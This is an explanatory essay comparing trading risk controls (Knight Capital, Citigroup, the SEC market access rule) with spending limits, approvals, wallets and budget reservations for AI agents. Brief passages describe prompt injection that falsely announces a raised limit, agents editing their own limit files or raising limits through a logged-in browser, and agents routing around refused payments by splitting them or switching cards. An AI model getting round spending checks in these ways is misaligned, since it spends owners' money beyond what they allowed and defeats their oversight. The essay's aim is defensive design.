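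Rejecting a legitimate order can also be expensive. In May 2018 a customer asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. Each side exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected both. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares to the closing auction with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase drove up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as intended, and the loss came from a hurried attempt to get around it. As the attempt also showed, a trader can easily defeat a limit on single orders by splitting them.

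Firms therefore have reasons to loosen their limits, especially in turbulent markets. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. In the 2022 accident, this control suspended only 8 orders, worth $2.4 billion. A limit on message rate seems to have suspended most of the others, since the Prudential Regulation Authority counted 234 alerts from it. Citigroup returned the price limit to 5 percent four days after the accident.

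A common compromise is a low soft limit and a much higher hard one. Under the New York settings, a basket worth $3 billion would pass the hard block for baskets even if the trader had meant to sell $58 million. Other hard blocks might stop parts of it, but otherwise the firm would depend on the trader to heed the soft warning. FIA recommends basing limits on typical activity in each instrument and reviewing them regularly. Both steps let a firm set a lower hard limit without blocking much ordinary business.

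### Limits on an agent's purchases

The same kinds of check are now appearing in payments by AI agents. In June 2026 Visa announced that it was connecting its payment network to OpenAI's ChatGPT so that agents could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that the company promised spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps. Users would choose the settings themselves, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*.

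A cap on each purchase works like a broker's limit on the value of each order. Visa's Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150. A $150 cap would block a $1,500 pair, but it would allow a $140 pair that another shop sells for $60. It would also allow ten separate $140 purchases unless there was a cap on the running total too.

A merchant list resembles the market access rule's ban on orders in securities that a customer may not trade. It can keep an agent away from an unknown or fraudulent shop. It is less useful with a large shop that sells almost everything, because the agent can still buy the wrong thing there.

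With an approval threshold, an agent makes small purchases on its own and asks the user about larger ones. Setting the threshold involves the same compromise as setting Citigroup's soft limit. At $20, the user of a busy agent may get several requests a day, and at $500, most mistakes will go through without the user's approval.

Neither report mentions a check for duplicates, which could matter as much for agents as for routers. If a shop's website fails to confirm an order, an agent may reasonably try again and buy the item twice, with each purchase within the cap and from an approved merchant. Visa's fraud monitoring might catch the second purchase, but a shopper can also have a good reason to buy two.

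These limits were still plans in June. Visa and OpenAI gave no launch date, and Visa warned on its product page that the final version "may not contain all of the features described" (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*).

### When a person approves every purchase

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, initially for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. It requires approval for purchases of any amount. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the user's card details from agents and "requires a security check for every purchase".

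Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The system also keeps a record of what the user approved.

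For the agent, this is a hard block. It doesn't have the real card number and gets no token without the user's approval, so it cannot pay through the wallet, regardless of its confidence in the purchase. For the user, the request is closer to a soft warning, because one quick gesture dismisses it and lets the payment go ahead. The scan proves who approved the purchase, but not that they read the request first.

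Evidence from Citigroup suggests that people stop reading requests they see often. In November 2020, a year and a half before the large accident, a pop-up warned a trader in London that some orders would go out with price limits attached. The trader closed it and later explained that traders often received this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had added limits by mistake. The limits slowed the orders' trading, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss.

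Citigroup also knew little about how often this happened. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had good reasons for overriding soft limits. A firm that counted overrides could find the warnings that traders almost always dismissed, then change those limits or make them hard blocks.

This evidence comes from one bank, whose traders were professionals working under time pressure. ChatGPT Wallet's approval request is also much better designed than a list of 711 messages, since it covers one purchase and shows the total. Shoppers spending their own money may take more care. But the trader in 2022 also approved a short final window with the correct total, despite having far more at stake than a typical shopper. Approval will probably work well for the first few purchases and for unusually large ones, and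 less well for routine repeat orders such as groceries.

The companies themselves do not expect people to approve every purchase forever. Forestell described a customer who approves purchases a thousand times, until "your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'" OpenAI expects users eventually to leave purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes the change. An agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button", Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

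Approval could be more effective if users were asked less often and only about unusual purchases, such as those from a new merchant or far above their usual spending. A hard cap that users can't override at the moment of payment could block the largest purchases. But a customer who accepts the offer in Forestell's example after a thousand approvals may do so because none of the purchases went wrong or because they stopped reading the requests long ago, and the record of approvals looks the same in both cases.

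Payment systems also refuse legitimate purchases, as Constantin reported. OpenAI warned that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud. Some companies refuse agents deliberately. Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. A refused purchase is usually only a nuisance, but an agent may respond by trying another shop, another card or two smaller payments, much as Citigroup's staff did with the rejected order in 2018. So a designer who adds a limit also has to decide what the agent may do after a refusal.

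## Caps on the running total: capital thresholds and agent budgets

Splitting a transaction does not get around a cap on the running total, because every part counts toward the same limit. The credit and capital thresholds in the market access rule are caps of this kind, and companies that build payment tools for AI agents have started to offer them too. Both kinds of cap use nearly the same arithmetic, and with both it is easy to make the mistake of counting only the transactions that have already gone through.

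### The exposure formula

A broker's system should accept a new order only if

positions held + orders outstanding + new order ≤ limit

Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million, holds $3 million of shares and has $1.5 million of unfilled buy orders. A new order for $500,000 would bring the total to exactly $5 million, so the system can accept it, but it must refuse an order for $600,000. When an unfilled order executes, its value moves from unfilled orders to shares held, and the total stays the same. Executions alone therefore can't push the customer over the limit later, so the system has to make its decision when the order arrives.

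Sell orders complicate the sum. If the customer offers $1 million of the shares for sale, their exposure will fall only if the order fills. A cautious system calculates the total twice, once as if only the outstanding buy orders fill and once as if only the sell orders do, and compares the larger result with the limit. It also has to let through orders that reduce a position, or a customer who reached the limit could not sell.

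Before the SEC adopted the market access rule, one commenter asked it to let brokers count only executed trades, then block new orders and cancel open ones after those trades had passed the limit. The SEC refused, and the example above shows why. A system that ignored outstanding orders would calculate a total of $3.6 million for a new $600,000 order and accept it. If a program sent 100 such orders before the first one filled, the system would get the same total each time, and the customer could end up with $63 million of shares.

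Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but the SEC found that these limits didn't count outstanding orders. This probably made little difference on 1 August 2012, because the router's orders turned into positions so quickly that executed trades alone would soon have passed any modest limit. Knight's bigger problem was that it had no firm-wide limit that could stop an order.

Counting every outstanding order in full can be too strict. A market maker might have $100 million of quotes in the market and expect only 2 percent of them to execute. The SEC allows a discount for unfilled orders, so the market maker might count only $2 million, provided it keeps checking the accuracy of its model. But a model based on normal trading is likely to be most wrong during a malfunction, when a program may send orders at prices that other traders are eager to accept.

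A broker can also divide a customer's limit among several markets, for instance $200,000 for each of five. This is simpler to run because the system at each market has to track only the customer's activity there. But the SEC did not allow a broker to raise the limit at one market by using what was left at another. The broker would have to reject an order to buy $300,000 of shares on one market even if the customer had $800,000 of unused credit on the other four.

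### What a working limit would have saved Knight

Knight's unwanted shares collected in its "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Knight had given the account a $2 million gross limit, which counted purchases and short sales together instead of offsetting them. The limit was not connected to the systems that sent orders, so the positions from the faulty orders reached more than 3,300 times the limit.

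A rough calculation shows how much the missing connection cost. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of gross positions in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, it would have reached the $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. The table repeats the calculation for higher limits, the last of which equals the shareholders' equity Knight had reported for September 2011.

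| Limit on gross positions | Time to reach it | Loss at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1.4 billion | 9 minutes 28 seconds | $98 million |
| None that could stop orders | 45 minutes | $466 million |

These figures assume that the positions grew evenly, which is unlikely. Knight's failed repair spread the fault from one server to the other seven, so the positions may well have grown faster afterwards. That would change the times in the table but not the losses, as long as the block took effect at once. If it didn't, each second of delay would have added about $2.5 million to the positions and $170,000 to the loss. Delay was a real possibility because Knight's main tool for monitoring positions fell behind when trading was busy, as it was that morning, and then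 produced inaccurate reports.

The 7 percent rate is probably too high for the smaller limits. Knight lost money largely because its own trades moved prices, and $2 million spread over 154 stocks is only about $13,000 in each, too little to move most of them.

A more serious difficulty is that the 33 Account also held legitimate positions. These would have used up part of the $2 million limit, and on a busy day they might have reached it by themselves. A hard block at $2 million might therefore have interrupted ordinary business often enough for someone to raise it or switch it off. But a much higher limit would still have been useful. Even one equal to the firm's entire equity would have cut the loss by almost four fifths.

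Knight would also have had to decide which orders to block. Child orders looked like parts of customer orders when the router sent them, and the shares reached the 33 Account only after the trades. A block tied to that account could therefore only have stopped the router after unwanted shares had begun to pile up. The firm-wide threshold the rule requires would have counted each child order before it went out, but it would also have covered the rest of Knight's trading, so Knight would have had to set it far above $2 million.

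The use of a gross limit also matters. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only about $350 million, so a $500 million limit on the net position would never have stopped the router.

### Limits on positions and limits on cash

A cap on positions limits exposure, which can differ from the amount lost. Most share positions lose only a fraction of their value before the owner can sell, but a short position can lose more than its original value because the seller must buy the shares back and their price has no upper limit.

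A program can also lose a lot without holding much. Suppose it buys $1 million of shares, sells them for $990,000 and does this 100 times. It loses $1 million, though its position never exceeds $1 million and returns to zero after every round. A firm needs a limit on losses to catch this. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, Knight had one for certain strategies of a single trading group, and trading in those strategies stopped automatically when their losses passed the limit.

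An agent with a prepaid balance of $100 can't lose more than $100 of its owner's cash, unless it can also borrow or buy on credit. But it can easily lose the whole balance, because money spent on the wrong thing often can't be recovered, while a trader can usually sell unwanted shares for most of what they cost. At Knight's rate of loss, about 7% of the value of its positions, a firm prepared to lose $140,000 could allow $2 million of positions, but an owner should give an agent only as much as they are prepared to lose.

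### The limits now on offer

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase supplies software that lets agents pay for online services through x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. The settings in Coinbase's *SpendControls* include caps on each payment and on total spending over a period, and lists of permitted recipients and currencies. Coinbase's example allows one cent per payment and five cents every 24 hours. The period is rolling, so at each payment the software adds up spending over the previous 24 hours. If the cap reset at midnight instead, an agent could spend its whole allowance at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later.

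All of these settings are optional. The cap on total spending covers only one currency, because the software cannot add up amounts in different currencies. If an owner caps spending in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, but does not restrict which currencies the agent can use, the agent may be free to spend without limit in another one. The market access rule has a similar gap, since a customer's debts in futures or swaps do not have to count toward the credit limit.

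Coinbase also offers a ready-made wallet for agents, in which the owner sets a maximum per call, such as five cents, and per session, such as $5. With those limits, which are Coinbase's own examples, an agent could spend $100 over 20 sessions, so the owner also needs to know what starts a new session.

*Custom Policies*, a guide from Circle, the company that issues USDC, describes caps per transaction, day, week and month. An owner who sets a limit across all networks must fill in all four. On many blockchains, the holder of a currency can approve another program to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts the full approved amount toward these caps when the agent submits the approval, much as a broker counts an order before anyone fills it, so it advises owners to approve only what each recipient needs.

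Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced its own wallets in July 2026. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes a main wallet for the account holder and separate "virtual wallets" for agents. Each virtual wallet can have an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum payment. For instance, a company could give every employee $100 a week for AI services, and an employee who ran out could ask an authorised person for more.

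Papper suggests that tight limits can give agents more freedom, because an owner has less reason to supervise an agent that controls $10 than one that controls $1,000. The argument is good for an agent comparing services that cost a few cents to try, but weaker for one that books flights, because any useful allowance would be large enough to need supervision.

At launch, customers could only claim a name for their wallet, and payments were to follow. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* points out that none of the three controls can express a rule relating one payment to another, such as a ban on paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour.

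### Ten payments at once

Agents often do several things at once, which can defeat a cap that works when payments come one at a time. Suppose an agent has $100 left and starts ten payments of $30 each. For each payment, the software checks that the remaining budget is at least $30, pays, and then subtracts $30. If the software checks all ten payments before subtracting any of them, it reads $100 each time and approves them all, so the agent spends $300. If the payments had come one at a time, the software would have approved three and refused the rest.

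This is the broker's mistake of ignoring outstanding orders in another form. The cure is to deduct each payment from the budget when the agent requests it, before it settles. Programmers call this a reservation. The exposure formula then becomes

money spent + money reserved + new payment ≤ budget

The software must check each payment against the budget and deduct it in one indivisible step, so that it cannot start checking a second payment until it has deducted the first. If ten requests for $30 each arrive against a $100 budget, the first three reduce the budget to $70, $40 and $10, and the software refuses the other seven.

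Coinbase says its software reserves money before paying, then confirms the deduction or reverses it once the outcome is known. If the outcome is unclear, the money stays reserved, so an error leaves the agent with too little to spend rather than too much. Coinbase does not offer these controls for Python, a very popular language for building agents. When InfoQ wrote about the wallets in August 2026, Cloudflare had not said how its allowance would handle simultaneous payments.

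*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment protocol for agents that spells out these steps. The software runs eight checks on each request, including the size of the payment, the recipient and the time of day. If a request fails, the software sends it to a person. The budget check comes last, and the software reserves the money in the same step. The software does not automatically approve payments in a currency for which the owner has set no limit, which closes the gap in Coinbase's optional settings.

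Wang's software releases a reservation only if it fails to sign the payment. Once the software has given the agent a signed payment, the money stays deducted even if the agent appears not to have sent the payment. The agent could still present it later, like a signed cheque.

The design also lets an owner give an agent several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, whereas a broker's order has to pass every check. If one policy has a $50 limit for daily use and another has a $500 limit for emergencies, the agent can make a $500 payment whenever the second policy's other conditions allow it.

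Wang also acknowledges that reservations do not control speed. An agent can spend its entire daily budget within seconds. A second cap over a much shorter period, such as $20 an hour within a budget of $100 a day, would give the owner time to notice. Wang specifies tests of how well the whole system blocks unauthorised payments but reports no results from them.

A cap on total spending works only if the software keeps a single total. If an owner runs ten copies of an agent and each copy tracks its own spending against a $100 limit, the real limit is $1,000. A total held only in a program's memory may also reset to zero when the program restarts. *Call a Paid Service*, Base's guide for developers on its blockchain, therefore says to "cap aggregate spend durably across processes".

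### Dividing a budget among several agents

An agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which also need money. The simplest safe method is to divide the budget in advance. If an agent with $100 gives $30 to each of two sub-agents, it keeps $40, and all three can work at the same time without sharing a total.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, generalize this into a rule that the sub-agents' budgets must never add up to more than the original budget. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent for unexpected costs and returning whatever a sub-agent does not use to a common pool. The pool reduces the waste from fixed shares, such as the unused credit of the customer with five separate market limits.

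Ye and Tan tested the rule on a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They measured the budget in tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for their models. In 50 trials, the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. The result is modest because a program can guarantee it by simple addition.

The agents' actual token use was harder to control. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. The system could count the tokens used by each model call only after the call had finished, so it could refuse the next call but not undo the last one. The 16,000-token excess would have slightly exceeded a 15 percent reserve on the total budget of 100,000.

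In another of their experiments, agents that wrote and corrected computer code used 90 percent fewer tokens when they worked under a contract. Their success rate fell from 60 to 53 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents under contract used about 3,500 tokens on average, far below their cap of 50,000. Most of the saving probably came from two other differences, which were that they were allowed only three rounds of corrections instead of six and that they were told in their instructions how much of the budget remained.

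*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes software that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the budget of the agent that delegates to it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 that gave a sub-agent minus $50 would have ended up with $150. Sikaroudi corrected this in the next version.

### Sixty-three overruns

The best-documented overruns so far are in agents' fees for using AI models, not in their purchases. Ye and Tan cite a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a system with no budget limit spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

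*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) examines fault reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from 21 popular projects for building or running agents. Khan searched the reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. Most of the others were requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing or broken. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

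These figures do not measure how often agents overspend. Khan selected projects partly because they offered budget settings or already had complaints about costs, then searched for more complaints. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, and the collection leaves out private incidents and software whose bug reports are not public. Khan acknowledges these limits and claims only that the problem recurs in many independent projects.

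As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without first filtering them for complaints about costs, and found likely budget problems in 12. This makes the problem less likely to be confined to a few badly run projects, but it still doesn't measure the risk to an individual user.

Khan also says that the collection contains no case of a developer preventing an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is to be expected in a collection of overruns, because owners have little reason to file a complaint when an agent stops at its limit.

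The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 reports, was an agent that kept retrying a failed task. Another 11 involved work handed to several sub-agents. These counts are approximate because a second person who sorted the reports independently often chose a different cause.

### Khan's test of shared budgets

To study the problem with sub-agents, Khan gave three of them a shared budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and had them call Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69, more than the budget. Khan ran each version of the software 30 times.

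| Version | Budget | Calls allowed, out of 3 | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, check and deduction separate | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with reservation, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with reservation, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

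The unsafe version overspent every time, and the three safer designs, one of which Khan tested with two budgets, never did. The first two rows give the most useful comparison because both versions had the same budget and made the same kind of call. The other rows are weaker evidence about overspending. With a budget of 100 units, even the unsafe version would have stayed within its limit. In the last row, Khan's prompt was much shorter and used only one unit per call, so three calls could not have exceeded the budget whatever the software did.

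Khan also set the model to give nearly the same answer each time, and acknowledges that the 30 runs are therefore closer to one demonstration repeated 30 times than to 30 independent tests. They still show that the fault is real and that a reservation fixes it.

Dividing the budget in advance has a different advantage, which is that the programming language can block double use of a budget before the program runs. Khan wrote that version in Rust, which can prevent a program from copying a value or using it twice. When Khan tried to give the same budget to two sub-agents, the program failed to compile. An ordinary counter with a proper reservation protects the money just as well, but only if the programmer builds it correctly.

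### The cost of reserving too much

The safer versions also refused calls that the budget could have covered. Since a call's cost was not known in advance, the software reserved 31 units for each one. The version with a shared budget of 60 allowed only one call because two reservations came to 62 units, although two calls would have cost only 46. It could have made the second call by waiting for the first to finish and return its 8 unused units. Dividing the budget in advance blocked every call, because each sub-agent received only 20 units.

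Khan's standard method of estimating costs reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. A method that adjusts its estimates as it goes typically reserves about twice the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly removes nearly all of the excess but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

In a trial with a working agent program and a budget of five cents, Khan's system completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost of the completed ones, but the system had to reserve several times a task's likely cost before starting it.

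Purchases at a fixed price largely avoid this problem because the agent can reserve the exact amount. Money can still stay reserved if it is unclear whether a payment went through. After three such payments of $30, an agent with a $100 budget would have $10 left to spend until someone checked what had happened or the spending period ended, even if none of the payments had gone through.

Estimates can also be too low. Many AI models now reason at length before they answer, and the companies that run them charge for this hidden reasoning. A program's limit on answer length does not necessarily cover the reasoning, so a single call can cost more than the software reserved. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the AI company's own controls on reasoning and using the reserved budget only as a second safeguard.

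## Where the check sits, who controls it and who answers for it

Even a well-chosen limit is useless if orders can bypass it or if the trader it restrains can change it. Orders at Knight could bypass the checks. The market access rule keeps traders from changing the checks by giving the broker sole control of them, and it requires the chief executive to certify them every year. For AI agents, it isn't settled who should control the checks or who should answer for them, and one of the first large US brokers to let agents trade has put most of the responsibility on its customers.

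### The last point before the market

Knight checked orders for errors in three systems: the one customers used to send orders, the one that managed orders inside the firm, and the one that filled some orders without using an outside venue. All three came before SMARS, the router that split parent orders into child orders. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market", at the point where child orders left SMARS.

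The rule requires a broker to prevent erroneous orders from entering the market, but its text doesn't mention routers or say where the checks should go. A check can prevent erroneous orders only if nothing after it can create new ones. Knight's router, SMARS, came after the checks and was built to create orders. On 1 August 2012 it received 212 sound orders and sent out millions of erroneous ones, so Knight had checked almost none of the orders that reached the market.

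The SEC (2010) may have had faulty routers in mind when it adopted the rule. An exchange that cannot offer the best price may have to send an order to one that can, and some brokers do this routing for exchanges. The SEC exempted this routing by brokers from every part of the rule except the check for erroneous orders, presumably because a router can malfunction even when the orders it receives are sound.

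Some firms feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC replied that the rule does not require several layers, so a broker with only one layer should put it last. Earlier checks are still worth having, since a mistake is easier to correct on the trader's screen than when the order is about to leave the broker. But overlapping checks can look redundant, as they did at Citigroup's London broker before it lost its duplicate test.

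### Comparing orders in with orders out

As an example of what Knight lacked, the SEC mentioned a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The order does not explain how to build one, but the arithmetic is simple. The control could accept a new child order only if

shares already traded + shares in open child orders + new child order ≤ size of the parent order

Suppose a customer orders 300 shares and the router sends lots of 100. If two lots have traded and a third is still open, a fourth would bring the total to 400, so the control blocks it. When the router cancels a lot, the control must keep counting it until the venue confirms the cancellation, because the lot can trade in the meantime. The control must also block any child order it cannot match to a parent order.

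This check would have stopped Power Peg at the first surplus order for each customer, before any price or size limit took effect. But Knight would have needed to build it separately from the router. Power Peg's own counter had done much the same job until Knight accidentally disabled it, and a second counter in the same program might have broken the same way.

Comparing child orders with their parent order cannot catch a mistake in the parent order itself. When Citigroup's trader entered a basket worth $444 billion in 2022, child orders that matched the basket would still have been wrong. The check also would not have helped in October 2011, when a Knight market-making desk quoted prices based on test data, because those quotes did not come from customers' orders.

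For an agent, the user's request takes the place of the parent order. If a user asks for one hotel room for two nights at under $400, the software should refuse to pay for a second room, even a cheap one. But a request in ordinary language has no separate field for quantity, and a payment company may receive little more than an amount and a recipient.

The comparison is easier to make afterwards. Robinhood, a US broker popular with individual investors, says its support staff can review a customer's instructions alongside what the agent did, which should help resolve disputes, according to Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Fireblocks, which holds and moves digital currency for businesses, advises them to compare the payments their agents signed with the payments that settled. Robinhood's staff can discover that an agent misunderstood its instructions,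 but only after the trade. Fireblocks' comparison would miss such a misunderstanding, because a payment for the wrong thing still settles as signed.

### Only the broker may change the limit

The rule requires a broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so its own staff must be able to watch them operate in real time, and only they may adjust them. The SEC wanted to stop brokers from relying on customers to check their own orders.

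Suppose a customer with a $5 million limit has used all of it by 2 p.m. and wants to buy another $600,000 of shares. The customer cannot raise the limit but can ask the broker to. The broker's staff might review the customer's finances and allow $6 million until the close. An independent software supplier may enter the change, but only if the broker specifically tells it to each time. The broker must record its reasons and should make sure the limit returns to $5 million the next day.

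Customers can also set lower limits for themselves. One firm told the SEC that sophisticated customers often do so, for instance to restrict one trader, and the SEC had no objection. But a broker cannot substitute a customer's system for its own, or rely on checks that the customer designed, built or maintains.

Among the firms that wanted more freedom, one argued that customers' technology could be just as effective as a broker's. Another warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of certain arrangements. The SEC accepted that some customers had good technology, but still insisted on independent checks.

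The SEC judges an outside supplier's independence by the substance of its relationship with the customer, so a technically separate supplier can still fail if it has business ties to the customer that could interfere with its work. An independent supplier may host the checks, but the broker must investigate whether they are effective and cannot just take the supplier's word, even if the supplier is an exchange.

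The exception for customers that are registered brokers covers tasks such as judging whether an investment suits the final customer or spotting signs of insider trading in the account. It requires a written contract, a prior investigation and regular reviews.

### Three places to put an agent's limit

An agent's owner can write a spending limit into the agent's instructions, build it into the program that runs the agent, or have a wallet provider, card issuer or broker enforce it.

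| Location of the limit | Who can change it | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The owner, and in effect anyone whose text the agent reads | Any payment, if the agent misreads or ignores the limit |
| The program that runs the agent | The developer, or anyone who controls the computer | Payments made by another route |
| The wallet provider, card issuer or broker | The account holder | Payments from other accounts; payments within the limit for the wrong thing |

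An instruction such as "never spend more than $50" influences an agent's choices but doesn't block a payment over the limit. The agent may misinterpret it. An attacker may also hide a false notice that the limit has changed in a web page the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The instruction is still useful because an agent given its budget can plan around it and avoid refused payments.

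A limit in the payment program works whatever the agent concludes, provided that every payment goes through that program. If the agent also has a card number or the key to a wallet, it can pay by another route, and the check is in the wrong place, as Knight's was. An agent that writes software may be able to edit the file that contains its limit. If it also wrote the payment program, it is much like a customer who builds the broker's checks.

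Fireblocks keeps the limit outside the agent. Its system is for companies whose agents pay through x402, the protocol that Coinbase's software also uses. Each payment must be signed with a private key, a secret number that controls the wallet. The agent never holds the key, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign. Before signing, Fireblocks applies the company's rules, which can include a cap on each payment, an hourly or daily cap, a list of approved recipients and an amount above which a person must approve the payment.

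The agent's own code contains no spending limit. Its default balance check only stops it from signing payments that the wallet could not cover. Fireblocks says its rules hold even if someone takes over the computer that runs the agent. This follows from the design, since the attacker, like the agent, would not have the key, but the company's guide contains no test results.

The protection also depends on the rules the company writes. Fireblocks warns that a funded wallet pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a rule forbids it. FIA recommends the opposite default for brokers, which is to refuse orders in any instrument that has no limit. Fireblocks advises companies to give each agent its own wallet with a small balance, so that a missing or badly written rule can cost no more than that balance.

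An agent must not be able to change a spending limit enforced outside it. Some agents operate a web browser, and if the owner is logged in to the wallet's settings in that browser, the agent may be able to raise its own limit. Fireblocks recommends that companies require two people to approve any change to the rules. A consumer could get some of the same protection from a separate login that the agent cannot use.

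A wallet provider usually has less information than the agent's own program about the purpose of a payment. A $40 payment to an approved shop looks the same to the provider whether the agent bought the right item or the wrong one. Fireblocks therefore suggests adding safeguards to the program, such as a list of permitted merchant sites and a confirmation step.

The companies that sell access to AI models could enforce a limit on what an agent spends with them, since they count its usage and can refuse its next request. The agent's owner needs to know whether a provider's budget setting blocks requests or only sends an alert. Southwest Securities received alerts in 2009, but the trading that exceeded its limits continued. An alert is even less useful if the agent runs overnight while its owner is asleep.

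### What Knight's chief executive signed

Giving the broker sole control does little when the broker's own router is at fault, because no outsider is setting the limits. The rule then depends on the firm's written description of its controls, its regular reviews and the chief executive's annual certificate, and Knight failed on all three.

Knight's compliance department began the description with a list of systems and some of their controls. In September 2011, nearly two months after the deadline, it drafted a fuller account that left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. A revised draft in January 2012 included parts of that group's business but omitted other important systems. Staff were still adding to it in March when the chief executive signed the certificate, knowing that revisions were pending.

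The gaps in the description also weakened the reviews. Staff had to find missing systems and correct errors before they could evaluate any controls. The firm adopted written procedures for the reviews in August 2011, but employees disagreed about what some of them required. Some thought they had to judge whether a control was good enough, and others thought they only had to confirm that it existed. The procedure for judging whether controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital thresholds or duplicate orders, two of the protections that Knight needed most on 1 August 2012.

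At Knight, a senior member of each business unit had to approve the reviewers' work, and a compliance analyst was supposed to check it twice a year. But none of the reviews covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction. Knight's record of its first assessment was also too poor for later reviewers to see what the assessment had missed.

Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied.

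The SEC treated the wording as a violation in itself, since having a process does not mean the controls work. But the correct wording would have made little practical difference, because the chief executive would presumably have signed it in good faith even though it was false.

Before the SEC adopted the rule, some firms proposed that another officer or an outside firm sign instead of the chief executive. The SEC insisted on the chief executive so that the most senior manager would take an interest in the controls. Knight's chief executive signed without anyone asking what would happen if the main router failed. An outside reviewer, which the settlement later required Knight to hire, might have asked. A company with many agents would similarly start with a complete list of them, showing which accounts each can use and who can change its limits.

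### Robinhood's separate accounts

In May 2026 Robinhood introduced a service that lets customers connect an AI agent from another company to a dedicated brokerage account (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to other services. The service began with stocks and later added options and cryptocurrency, Finder reports. The broker TradeStation offers a similar connection, according to WatersTechnology's *Stopgaps and fail-safes*.

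The agent can trade only in the dedicated account, with money the customer has moved there. But it receives the numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, along with positions, balances and order history, according to lawyers from the firm Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog. The customer can review trades before the agent places them or let it trade without confirmation.

Keeping the money separate puts a hard cap on losses if the agent buys shares with cash. The cap is less secure if the account allows trades that can lose more than the money put up for them, such as short sales and some options.

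Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for the agent's trades. The disclosures in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* add that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Customers must monitor their positions and make sure that the agent works as intended, yet Robinhood warns them that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". In an agreement for customers who test an agent, Robinhood advises them not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose.

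These terms settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss. Under the market access rule, whichever broker sends the order to an exchange or alternative trading system must still check the order's price and size, look for duplicates and apply its credit limits. But those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could lose $5,000 of a customer's money on fully funded trades of normal size at market prices without triggering any of them.

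### Thirteen questions for the SEC

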